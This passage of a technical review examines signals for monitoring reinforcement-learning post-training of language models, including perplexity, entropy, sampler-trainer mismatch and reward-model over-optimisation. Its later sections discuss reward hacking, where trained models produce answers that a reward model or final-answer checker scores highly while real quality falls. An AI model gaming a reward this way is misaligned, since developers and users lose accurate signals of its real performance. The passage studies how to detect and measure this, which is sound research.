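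A rise in perplexity is also harder to interpret after reinforcement learning than after editing. An edit should leave a model's general predictions alone, so any large rise is a bad sign. Training on maths problems is supposed to change the model, so some rise in perplexity on Wikipedia and novels is expected. An ordinary GRPO run would give a baseline. If IPA raised perplexity much more than GRPO did after the same number of steps, specialisation in maths would be a less convincing explanation. It would also make sense to measure perplexity on two fixed texts, one of general prose and one of correct worked solutions.

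A fixed perplexity threshold wouldn't transfer between projects. In an example from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the same model on the same text has a perplexity of 19.44 when the text is split into separate windows of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when each window overlaps the last by half, because the model then has more context for its predictions. A developer who changed this setting in the middle of a run could create a false alarm or hide a real problem.

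### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

A second use of perplexity as a warning, from 2025, concerns the training software. Reinforcement learning systems often use one program, the sampler, to write answers quickly and another, the trainer, to update the weights. The two may store numbers at different precision or calculate differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. GRPO's usual ratio compares the trainer's new probabilities with its old ones, which assumes that the old ones also describe how the sampler chose the tokens. Li credits *When Speed Kills Stability*, a September 2025 analysis he co-wrote, with identifying this assumption as a key cause of unstable training. *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* also links the mismatch to extreme probability ratios, sudden jumps in KL divergence and brittle training.

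To detect the mismatch, verl computes two perplexities on the same sampled answers, one from the sampler's probabilities and one from the trainer's, and divides them:

$$\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{trainer}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{sampler}}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(o_t)}{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(o_t)}\right)$$

The sampler wrote the text, so its perplexity is an own-text perplexity and the trainer's is a reference perplexity. Dividing the trainer's perplexity by the sampler's cancels the entropy, so the logarithm of this ratio is, on average, the KL divergence of the sampler from the trainer. A ratio of 1 means that the two agree.

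The values that matter here are tiny compared with those in model editing. Li gives 0.999 and 1.001 as typical bounds on the average ratio per token for discarding answers. These bounds are less strict than they look, because over an answer of 7,168 tokens, a ratio of 1.001 per token compounds to a factor of about 1,300 in the probability of the whole answer.

Averages can also hide disagreement. Suppose the trainer gives one token half the probability that the sampler gave it, and another token twice as much. The logarithms cancel and the perplexity ratio is exactly 1. For this reason verl offers a second estimate of the same divergence:

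$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\rho_t - \ln\rho_t - 1\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(o_t)}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(o_t)}$$

Each term is zero when the two programs agree on a token and positive otherwise, so the terms can't cancel out. The two tokens contribute 0.19 and 0.31, for an average of 0.25, while the typical limit is between 0.001 and 0.01.

A single bad token in a long answer is harder to find. If the two programs assign one token out of 7,168 probabilities that differ by a factor of 148 and agree on the rest, the perplexity ratio changes by only 0.07%, which is within Li's bounds. Another verl option uses the largest value of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln\rho_t)^2$ in the answer instead of an average. That value is about 12.5 here, far above the limits of 1.5 to 3 that Li lists for single tokens.

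These measures are becoming routine. *Training Inference Mismatch* explains that Swift, another training framework, can record KL divergence, perplexity and related statistics without altering the training. But the manuals for both frameworks only specify what to monitor. They don't include data on how often the ratio moved before a run failed, so the evidence for perplexity as an alarm is weaker here than it is for edited models.

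Tan and colleagues blame the collapse under IPA on a mismatch between layer 6 and the full policy, which is different from a mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. A sampler-trainer mismatch would presumably have affected their ordinary GRPO runs too, and those improved.

### Repetition looks like success

Suppose a model gets stuck on one word and predicts each repeat with a probability of 0.95. The perplexity of the repeated stretch is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, close to the best possible value of 1. Good prose is less predictable and may have a perplexity of 20, which means that the typical token had a probability of about 0.05. Ranking texts by low perplexity would therefore place the repeated word above the good prose.

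Longer loops make perplexity look even better. A sound solution of 1,000 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 0.3 nats has a perplexity of 1.35. If the model writes those 1,000 tokens but then repeats itself up to the 7,168-token limit instead of finishing, with a probability of 0.95 for each repeated token, the perplexity of the whole answer drops to 1.09. If this happened in more and more answers during a run, own-text perplexity would fall steadily.

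A reference model rarely helps detect repetition, because once a phrase has appeared several times, almost any language model will predict it again. This is partly why Macocco and colleagues found no rank correlation between perplexity and fluency in steered text. Perplexity on human text has a different weakness. The model predicts each token from the human-written text before it, so it never continues its own output. It could predict human sentences quite well and still fall into a loop when generating a few hundred tokens on its own.

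The layer 35 run is a real example, because its entropy settled near that of the ordinary GRPO run despite severe repetition. Entropy in the GRPO run fell quickly towards zero, so that model's perplexity on its own text must have fallen towards 1, and the layer 35 model's would have ended up close to the same value. A perplexity near 1 can therefore come from a model that has become reliably good at maths or from one that can't stop repeating itself.

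Other measures cover these gaps, and most are cheap:

| Damage | Own-text perplexity | Reference perplexity | Human-text perplexity | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | Falls | Usually falls | May not change | Share of different words, answer length |
| Nonsense written with confidence | Low | Rises | Usually rises | Reference perplexity is enough |
| Fluent text with little variety between answers | Falls | Often falls | Usually rises | Comparison of several answers to one problem |
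| Fluent text with wrong reasoning | Could go either way | Could go either way | Could go either way | Accuracy, and a reader for the steps |

Answer length exposed the problem in the layer 35 run. The share of distinct words probably would have too, though a fair comparison needs passages of equal length, because longer texts repeat more words even when they are good.

Measures of repetition can also miss a collapse, because a jumble of unrelated words is very varied. Yang and colleagues also scored their two GPT-2-XL models on n-gram entropy, a measure of how varied a text's short word sequences are, which model-editing researchers use to test fluency. The collapsed model scored 612 and the working one 643, a difference of 5%, while their human-text perplexities differed by a factor of about 92. Human-text perplexity is therefore worth tracking alongside repetition. Measuring it takes one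 pass over a fixed text, which can be as short as 50 sentences, and requires no new answers from the model.

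## What do changes in entropy reveal, and what do they miss?

In ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems, the entropy of the full policy usually drops within the first few hundred updates and ends up near zero. Researchers call this entropy collapse. The name is confusing here because accuracy normally rises as entropy falls, whereas the collapse under IPA destroyed accuracy.

### Why rewarding correct answers lowers entropy

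Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a formula for how one update changes entropy. They assume that training can adjust each token's score independently. If an update changes the score of token $j$ by $\Delta u_j$, the entropy at that position changes by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{j\sim P}\left(\ln P_j,\ \Delta u_j\right)$$

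Entropy falls when tokens that were already likely gain probability. In the four-word example, raising the score of *blue* by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.026 nats, while raising the score of *refrigerator* by the same amount increases entropy by about 0.011 nats.

GRPO raises the scores of tokens in the better answers. Most of those tokens were already likely, because the model wrote the answers itself, and a reasonably well-calibrated model is right more often when it is confident. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between tokens' log-probabilities and their advantages stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy problems and peaked early on, when entropy fell fastest. A few tokens had a disproportionate influence. At the first step, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

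Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, traced the fall mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which are those in the better answers. This fits the formula. Rewarding a likely token concentrates the distribution further, while penalising a likely token in a wrong answer passes some of its probability to the alternatives. (Penalising an unlikely token does lower entropy, but the model seldom writes one.)

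GRPO's clip adds to the imbalance. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct answer from 0.01 stops improving the objective at 0.012, but a token that starts above 0.83 can never reach its limit. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, entropy increased instead of collapsing.

The number of updates per batch also affects entropy. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one, two or four updates on each batch of answers. With two or four updates, entropy fell much faster and final test scores were lower than with one. Tan and colleagues make 16 updates per batch, so the fast drop in entropy in their GRPO run isn't surprising.

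### Does a model pay for accuracy with entropy?

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve links accuracy on test problems, $R$, to entropy on the training problems:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each model and kind of task (maths or coding). The 11 base models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Since $e^H$ is roughly a model's perplexity on its own text, the curve implies that accuracy is roughly linear in that perplexity.

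Suppose $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.7. Accuracy is then 37% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. Accuracy can't exceed 50%, because entropy can't go below zero. Cui and colleagues infer that running out of entropy limits what training can achieve. On average across the 11 models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

When fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the curve also predicted their accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm did not change the fitted curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

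But a good fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could link them even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues limit their claim to runs without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, and acknowledge that other researchers saw different patterns with other models or with answers from another policy.

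Jin and colleagues showed that accuracy can rise without a loss of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B while holding its entropy near the level it had before training. Accuracy on AIME24 still rose, and it ended higher than in a run where entropy collapsed. They also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. If higher accuracy always came with lower entropy, the correlations would be strongly negative, but the only strongly negative one was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. The correlation was +0.42 on AIME24, +0.09 on MATH500 and +0.63 on a test of following instructions.

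On this curve, accuracy can only rise as entropy falls, so the curve can't describe an inner-layer training run that ends with low entropy and bad text, as the layer 35 run did.

### A falling curve fits both success and failure

In the four-word example, entropy would have fallen to the same 0.17 nats if training had put 97% of the probability on *refrigerator* instead of *blue*.

Training can also raise the probability that real models give to wrong answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct answers a higher probability per token than its wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap. Adding a term to lower entropy made this overconfidence worse, while adding one to raise entropy reduced it. So part of the fall in entropy comes from growing confidence in wrong answers, even in a run that improves the model overall.

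Falling entropy can also mean that the model has settled too early on a mediocre method. A developer could check for this by testing whether several attempts at the same problem still differ, since Jin and colleagues found that the variety of a model's answers closely follows its entropy.

### Entropy can also rise because the text is breaking down

Suppose a model is completely certain of every token, so that its entropy is zero, and then changes in one of two ways:

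| Change | Average entropy | Effect on a 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| At one position in four, it splits evenly between two good words | 0.173 nats | More varied wording, no errors |
| At every position, it spreads 1% of the probability evenly over the rest of Qwen3's vocabulary | 0.175 nats | About ten random tokens |

The averages are almost identical, although one model has gained useful options and the other now writes nonsense every hundred words or so. A tail of unlikely tokens adds a lot of entropy relative to its total probability because it contains so many tokens. Even so, entropy can rise only slightly when the damage is real. If the tail holds 0.1% of the probability instead of 1%, entropy rises by only about 0.02 nats, yet 63% of 1,000-token answers contain at least one random token.

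He and colleagues added an entropy bonus, a term that rewards the model for spreading out its next-token distribution. They tried five weights for the bonus, and with all but the smallest, entropy eventually shot up and the model collapsed. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 and later versions that had the opposite problem, an "entropy-explosion trap". When entropy first collapses and then explodes, Verma recommends checking it together with the spread of rewards and the length of answers.

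Tan and colleagues also saw entropy rise during the inner phase of BuPO on all four models. On Qwen3-4B, the 50-step inner phase that ruined the model presumably began with much the same 30 steps as the phase that improved it, so a developer couldn't tell the two runs apart by a rise in entropy during those steps. It would help to record how much probability falls outside the 20 or so most likely tokens, because that share grows when probability spreads to unlikely tokens but barely changes when the model splits it between two good words.

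### Do entropy bonuses help?

The results of adding a bonus range from better accuracy to total failure:

| Experiment | Weight on the bonus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 0.0001 or 0.001 | Little effect on entropy |
| Cui and colleagues | 0.005 | Stable entropy, but accuracy no better than in other runs |
| Cui and colleagues | 0.01 | Entropy exploded |
| He and colleagues, early runs | 0.001 or 0.005 | The larger weight kept entropy higher and gave better test scores |
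| He and colleagues, later runs | 0.0001 | Entropy still fell towards zero |
| He and colleagues, later runs | 0.0005 to 0.01 | Entropy eventually shot up and the model collapsed |
| Jin and colleagues | Adjusted during training | Entropy near its starting level, higher accuracy on AIME24 |

A weight of 0.005 worked better in He and colleagues' early runs but ruined the later ones, which started from a model that had already been through one stage of training. The data also matter, since with the weight fixed at 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of maths problems and rose steadily on another.

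The way a bonus works explains part of this. Its push on each token's score is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial u_j} = -P_j\left(\ln P_j + H\right)$$

For the four words, this is −0.26 for *blue*, +0.04 for *green* and +0.11 for both *clear* and *refrigerator*. The bonus helps the absurd *refrigerator* as much as the sensible *clear* because they have the same probability. In a real vocabulary, most of the unlikely tokens are absurd. He et al. suspect that this is why entropy can become unstable under a bonus.

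As a remedy, He and colleagues adjust the weight of the entropy bonus automatically. At each step, they raise the weight by 0.005 if entropy is below a target of 0.2 nats and lower it by the same amount if entropy is above the target. The bonus switches off whenever entropy exceeds the target. This method raised test scores in a run with four updates per batch, but entropy remained unstable. They recommend it only for one or two updates per batch. Jin and colleagues used the same method with the model's starting entropy as the target.

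Other researchers try to protect only the uncertainty that seems useful. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and where a model checks or corrects its own work. The paper adds a limited entropy term to each token's advantage, which gives more credit to tokens the model wrote when it was uncertain. No gradient passes through this term, so it doesn't reward the model for spreading probability across more tokens.

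Cui and colleagues instead limit updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance. One version, KL-Cov, penalises changes to between 0.02% and 0.2% of tokens. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 38.6% with plain GRPO to 40.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 45.8% to 52.2% on Qwen2.5-32B. After entropy levelled off in the plain run, it was still more than ten times as high with KL-Cov. Yet when they varied the strength of the intervention, they found no relationship between entropy and performance. Performance probably depends more on which tokens remain uncertain than on average entropy.

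Preventing a very early fall in entropy seems worthwhile, but using a fixed entropy bonus to do it is risky. A bonus on the full policy would also have been wrong for IPA on layer 6, where entropy was already rising as the model got worse. A bonus that adjusted automatically, with the starting entropy as its target, would have stayed off.

### Does reinforcement learning change entropy inside the network?

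So far, entropy has meant the last layer's entropy. Two groups have measured how entropy changes from layer to layer before and after further training, and they seem to disagree. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training, including reinforcement learning, barely alters the pattern. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, find that post-training keeps entropy high until much deeper in the network. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10. In a version trained with reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 nats until between layers 15 and 20.

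Their methods differ in almost every respect:

| | Tan and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models before and after training | Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-4B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B; Llama 3 models and OctoThinker | Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math models, each with a post-trained version |
| Normalise a layer's output before the unembedding? | No | Yes |
| Problems | The MATH test set | Several maths benchmarks; the fullest comparison keeps only problems that the trained model solves and the base model fails |
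| Quantity compared | The pattern of rises and falls in entropy across layers | The entropy at each layer, and the layer at which it first drops to 0.25 nats |

The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement. Both papers use Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model in a comparison, but Tan and colleagues compare it with a model that learned by imitating another model's written answers, not by reinforcement learning. OctoThinker comes from continued training on text. That leaves Qwen3-4B, which Tan and colleagues describe as post-trained with reinforcement learning. But according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen post-trained its smaller models mainly by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one. So the evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't change the pattern is weak.

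Measuring entropy without normalisation could hide a real change. The four-word distributions from before and after training have entropies of 1.21 and 0.17 nats. If the hidden states behind them were a tenth as long, the entropies would be 1.385 and 1.364, and a difference of more than one nat would shrink to 0.02. If the lower layers have short hidden states, their entropy without normalisation would therefore look high before and after training, whatever had changed. With normalisation, however, a change in how the lower layers encode their predictions could look like a change in certainty.

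Meng and colleagues' choice of problems probably exaggerates the effect they found. Their fullest comparison uses only problems that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong. They also report that, within a single base model, correct answers tend to stay uncertain until deeper layers than wrong answers do. Some of the gap between the two models would therefore appear even if training had changed nothing inside the network. This can't easily explain the whole gap, because the link within one model is weak. Given one correct and one wrong answer, picking the one that stays uncertain until a deeper layer would be right only about 60% of the time.

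The groups' measurements are compatible even though their broad conclusions conflict, because the groups never measured the same pair of models in the same way. A direct test would compare one model before and after ordinary GRPO, running both versions on the same fixed solutions and reading every layer with and without normalisation. Tan and colleagues' GRPO runs would supply suitable pairs.

Final entropy can be low while entropy in the middle layers is high, so reinforcement learning could make a model commit later and more firmly. IPA on layer 6 pushes toward earlier commitment, because it trains an early layer to predict the finished answer's tokens. If good reasoning depends on late commitment, a long inner phase might do harm by making the model commit too soon. However, Meng and colleagues' evidence that reasoning depends on late commitment is only a correlation, and 30 steps of IPA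 followed by GRPO improved Qwen3-4B. Measuring the depth at which entropy falls, after 30, 50 and 70 inner steps and again after the GRPO phase, would show whether early commitment accompanies the damage.

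## Do these signals warn in time that a proxy is being over-optimised?

How useful a warning is depends on the proxy. When the proxy is an inner layer, the damage shows up in the reward, so another signal helps only if it changes before the reward does. In the layer 6 runs by Tan and colleagues, such a signal would have had about twenty steps in which to do this.

A warning separate from the reward matters much more when the proxy is the reward itself, because the measured reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Training can produce answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

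A program that checks final answers can fail in the same way. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ as the difference between what the developer wants, $r^*$, and what the evaluator measures, $\tilde r$:

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

A checker that scores only the final answer gives a sound derivation and an invented one the same reward if they end in the same number. The benchmarks in the BuPO experiments also score only final answers, so they would not reveal invented derivations.

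### True reward rises, then falls

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning without a KL penalty or best-of-$n$ sampling, which has the model write $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

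Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward, measured relative to the start, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are different for the two methods. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which puts the peak later and higher.

Setting the slope of the reinforcement learning curve to zero gives the peak:

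$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the true reward peaks at $d = 4.48$ (a KL divergence of about 20 nats), where the gain is 1.79. By 148 nats the gain has fallen to zero.

The shape around the peak is the same whatever the constants are. At $x$ times the peak distance, the model keeps this share of its best gain:

$$\frac{R(x d^*)}{R^*} = x\,(1 - \ln x)$$

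Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the true reward peaks at step 100, an alarm that stops training at step 141 would preserve 92% of the best gain, one at step 200 would preserve 61%, and one at step 272 would preserve none. A late alarm would do far less harm here than in the layer 6 runs, where 20 extra inner steps left the model worse than it started.

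The proxy's own score doesn't reveal the peak, because it kept rising, roughly in line with $d$. KL divergence also climbs steadily before and after the peak, so it shows how far the model has moved from its starting point but not how much further it can go before the peak. A safe KL divergence for one method also doesn't indicate a safe value for another. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of only 5.9 nats, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence for the same amount of optimisation.

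Still, the curves can give advance warning if someone measures the true reward early on. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. In the invented example, readings of 1.00 at 1 nat and 1.45 at 4 nats would be enough to predict the peak at 20 nats. But an error of 0.05 in the second reading would move the predicted peak to about 13 or 33 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is also unreliable close to the start, where its slope is infinite, so a developer would want more than two readings.

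### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but over-optimisation still occurs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With loose constraints, it often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

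The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the formula's logarithm isn't essential. The training loss was no help as a warning, because among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy with which a model ranked the pairs was clearly related to the quality of its summaries.

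On held-out examples, the models gave the preferred summaries lower and lower probabilities as training went on. The win rate rose at first as these probabilities fell, then dropped once they had fallen past a certain point. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement. Perplexity on these summaries therefore rose both while the models were getting better and while they were getting worse, so stopping at the first rise would have ended training while it was still useful.

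### A KL budget set by the amount of data

More recent work tries to set the limit before training starts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much KL divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, each prompt makes a share $p$ of the answers relevant, and the developer has $M$ comparisons. With a KL budget of $K$, the gain can't exceed

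$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ passes the logarithm, the data can't support any further gain. If we assume for simplicity that $p = 1$, this limit on $K$ is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the largest possible gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true reward and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The best true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root).

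For a developer, the rule of thumb is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. The rule is less useful for choosing an exact stopping point, because the value of $p$ for real prompts is unknown and the formula limits the gain without predicting how fast quality falls afterwards. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of existing answers, so their budgets may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

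### Signals inside the models

Another approach is to look for over-optimised answers in a network's hidden states. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to compress each answer into a small representation that keeps mainly what helps to predict preferences. In this representation, answers that GPT-4 judged over-optimised, for example because they were repetitive or too cautious, tended to lie far from the answers the language model wrote before reinforcement learning.

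Their index groups the new answers into clusters $C_i$ and finds the distance $d_i$ from each cluster's centre to the nearest old answer:

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\,d_i$$

Suppose 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, so the index is 10. If ten of them move to a cluster at a distance of 8, the index rises to 89. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues propose using the index to trigger early stopping.

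The jump coincided with the appearance of the outliers, which is good evidence that the index detects them but doesn't establish that it rises before quality falls. Miao and colleagues describe the detection as timely but acknowledge "some latency". Each time the index is computed, a set of test answers must also be generated and encoded.

The following year, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, moved from the reward model to the language model. They define the energy loss of layer $\ell$ as

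$$\Delta E_\ell(x) = \lVert h^{\text{in}}_\ell(x)\rVert_1 - \lVert h^{\text{out}}_\ell(x)\rVert_1$$

where $h^{\text{in}}_\ell$ and $h^{\text{out}}_\ell$ are the hidden states entering and leaving the layer, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. If a layer receives (3, −1, 2) and passes on (2, −1, 1), the sums are 6 and 4 and the energy loss is 2. The figure for an answer is the average over its tokens.

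Energy loss in the last layer rose gradually during reinforcement learning in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It rose more in answers that GPT-4 marked as reward hacking than in normal ones. Miao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss lowers the maximum amount of information that an answer can share with its prompt. That fits the kind of hacking they study, where answers are well formed but less relevant.

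The researchers found this association between bad answers and high energy loss by sorting answers after the fact. Energy loss rose from early in training, presumably even while the models were still improving, so a rise alone does not warn of over-optimisation. A developer would need a threshold, fixed in advance, that separates healthy runs from over-optimised ones.

The same paper also uses energy loss during training, subtracting a penalty from the reward when the last layer's energy loss differs from that of the starting model. With Llama3-8B, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers on all four test sets to those from training with a KL penalty. On questions about helpfulness, for example, the method won 59% of comparisons and lost 11%. The method seems to work, but once training holds energy loss down, a low reading is no longer independent evidence that the answers are good.

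Hidden states also carry information about preferences. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of pairs of answers in the language model being trained. The states were less alike when one answer was preferred and the other rejected than when both had the same label, and the gap widened in deeper layers. In the deep layers, pairs with less similar states also tended to have larger differences in reward.

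A system published in January 2026 feeds the language model's last hidden states into the reward model and updates a small part of the reward model at every step. It raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, by 5.2 to 8.0 points over ordinary training. The system can correct the reward model during training, but nothing in it signals when to stop. The updates also use no new human labels. They treat the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest as the preferred and rejected ones, so if the reward model gives its top score to a bad answer, the update reinforces the mistake.

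### Expected reward can rise as the best answer disappears

Some failures don't need a flawed reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, proved in November 2026 that training on an accurate reward can nearly eliminate the best answer while the average reward improves at every step. They call this coverage collapse. Coverage here is the average number of attempts a model needs to produce a best answer:

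$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of best answers to prompt $x$. A lower number is better.

The theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, there is a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ grows to $\exp(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}))$ before the average reward comes within $\varepsilon$ of its maximum. ($\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors".) After this growth, training needs an exponential number of steps to recover. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 1/64 to 1/6,400 makes the exponent about ten times as large. The result holds with exact gradients, so noise isn't the cause.

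A small example shows the mechanism, though it is not the construction in the proof. Suppose there are 102 possible answers. The best has a reward of 1, a good one has a reward of 0.9, and the other 100 are wrong and get nothing. REINFORCE changes the score $u_j$ of each answer in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u_j} = P_j\,(r_j - J)$$

where $J$ is the average reward. The best answer beats the average by more than the good one does, but the model writes the good one three times as often. At the start, the good answer's score therefore rises more than twice as fast. With a learning rate of 0.2, training goes like this:

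| | Start | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Probability of the best answer | 16.7% | 11.6% | 2.1% |
| Probability of the good answer | 50% | 73% | 96% |
| Entropy over answers, in nats | 2.55 | 1.45 | 0.25 |
| KL divergence from the start, in nats | 0 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

Entropy falls as reward rises, just as it would if the model were converging on the best answer. KL divergence stays small because the starting model already gave the good answer a high probability, so neither measure warns of over-optimisation. Sampling several answers does give a warning, because the chance that at least one answer in eight is the best drops from 77% to 16%.

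This can't happen on a single problem if the checker gives only 1 or 0, because the average reward is then the probability of a correct answer. It could still happen across problems if accuracy rose on easy ones by more than it fell on hard ones. The Pass@K scores that Tan and colleagues report, broken down by difficulty, would be a suitable way to check for this.

### A growing mismatch in a larger model

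In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (February 2026), Dong, Fu and colleagues tracked several signals through long runs of reinforcement learning on maths. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. One signal was the mismatch between the sampler, which writes the answers, and the trainer, which updates the weights. They measured it by dividing the trainer's probability for each token by the sampler's, then taking the standard deviation of this ratio over all tokens in a step.

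The mismatch grew during training, even though both programs received the same weights at every step. Dong and colleagues argue that the errors don't just add noise. Leaving out clipping, they show that the mismatch adds an unintended term to the objective:

$$\Delta\mathcal{J} \approx \sum_{i,t}\text{Cov}\left(X_{i,t},\ \frac{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(o_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(o_{i,t})}\right)$$

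where $X_{i,t}$ is what token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes to the intended objective. Training can increase this term by making the two programs disagree in a particular pattern, which makes the mismatch worse.

To test this, they reweighted tokens to correct the objective without changing either program. The mismatch then grew more slowly, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy on AIME24 improved. Clipping also seemed to contribute. When they narrowed the upper clipping range from 0.28 to 0.2, which clips more tokens, the mismatch grew faster. By update 400, the tightest setting clipped about 0.35% of tokens and the loosest about 0.13%.

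This is some of the better evidence that a monitored quantity is part of the cause and not just a symptom. But Dong and colleagues plot the mismatch, entropy, reward and accuracy side by side without measuring which changes first. Because the mismatch changes gradually, it is also unclear what value should count as an alarm.

### Did any signal move first?

None of these studies establishes a useful lead time for a signal that works without measuring true quality:

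| Study | Signal | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Perplexity of the full policy | Order unclear |
| Gao and colleagues | KL divergence | Rose steadily before and after the peak |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Probability of held-out preferred answers | Fell before and after the peak |
| Miao and colleagues | Outlier index in the reward model | Jumped when outliers appeared, with some delay |
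| Miao and colleagues | Energy loss in the last layer | Rose throughout; link to bad answers found afterwards |
| Huang and colleagues | Similarity of hidden states | Not tested as a warning |
| Dong and colleagues | Mismatch between programs, entropy | Changed gradually alongside accuracy |

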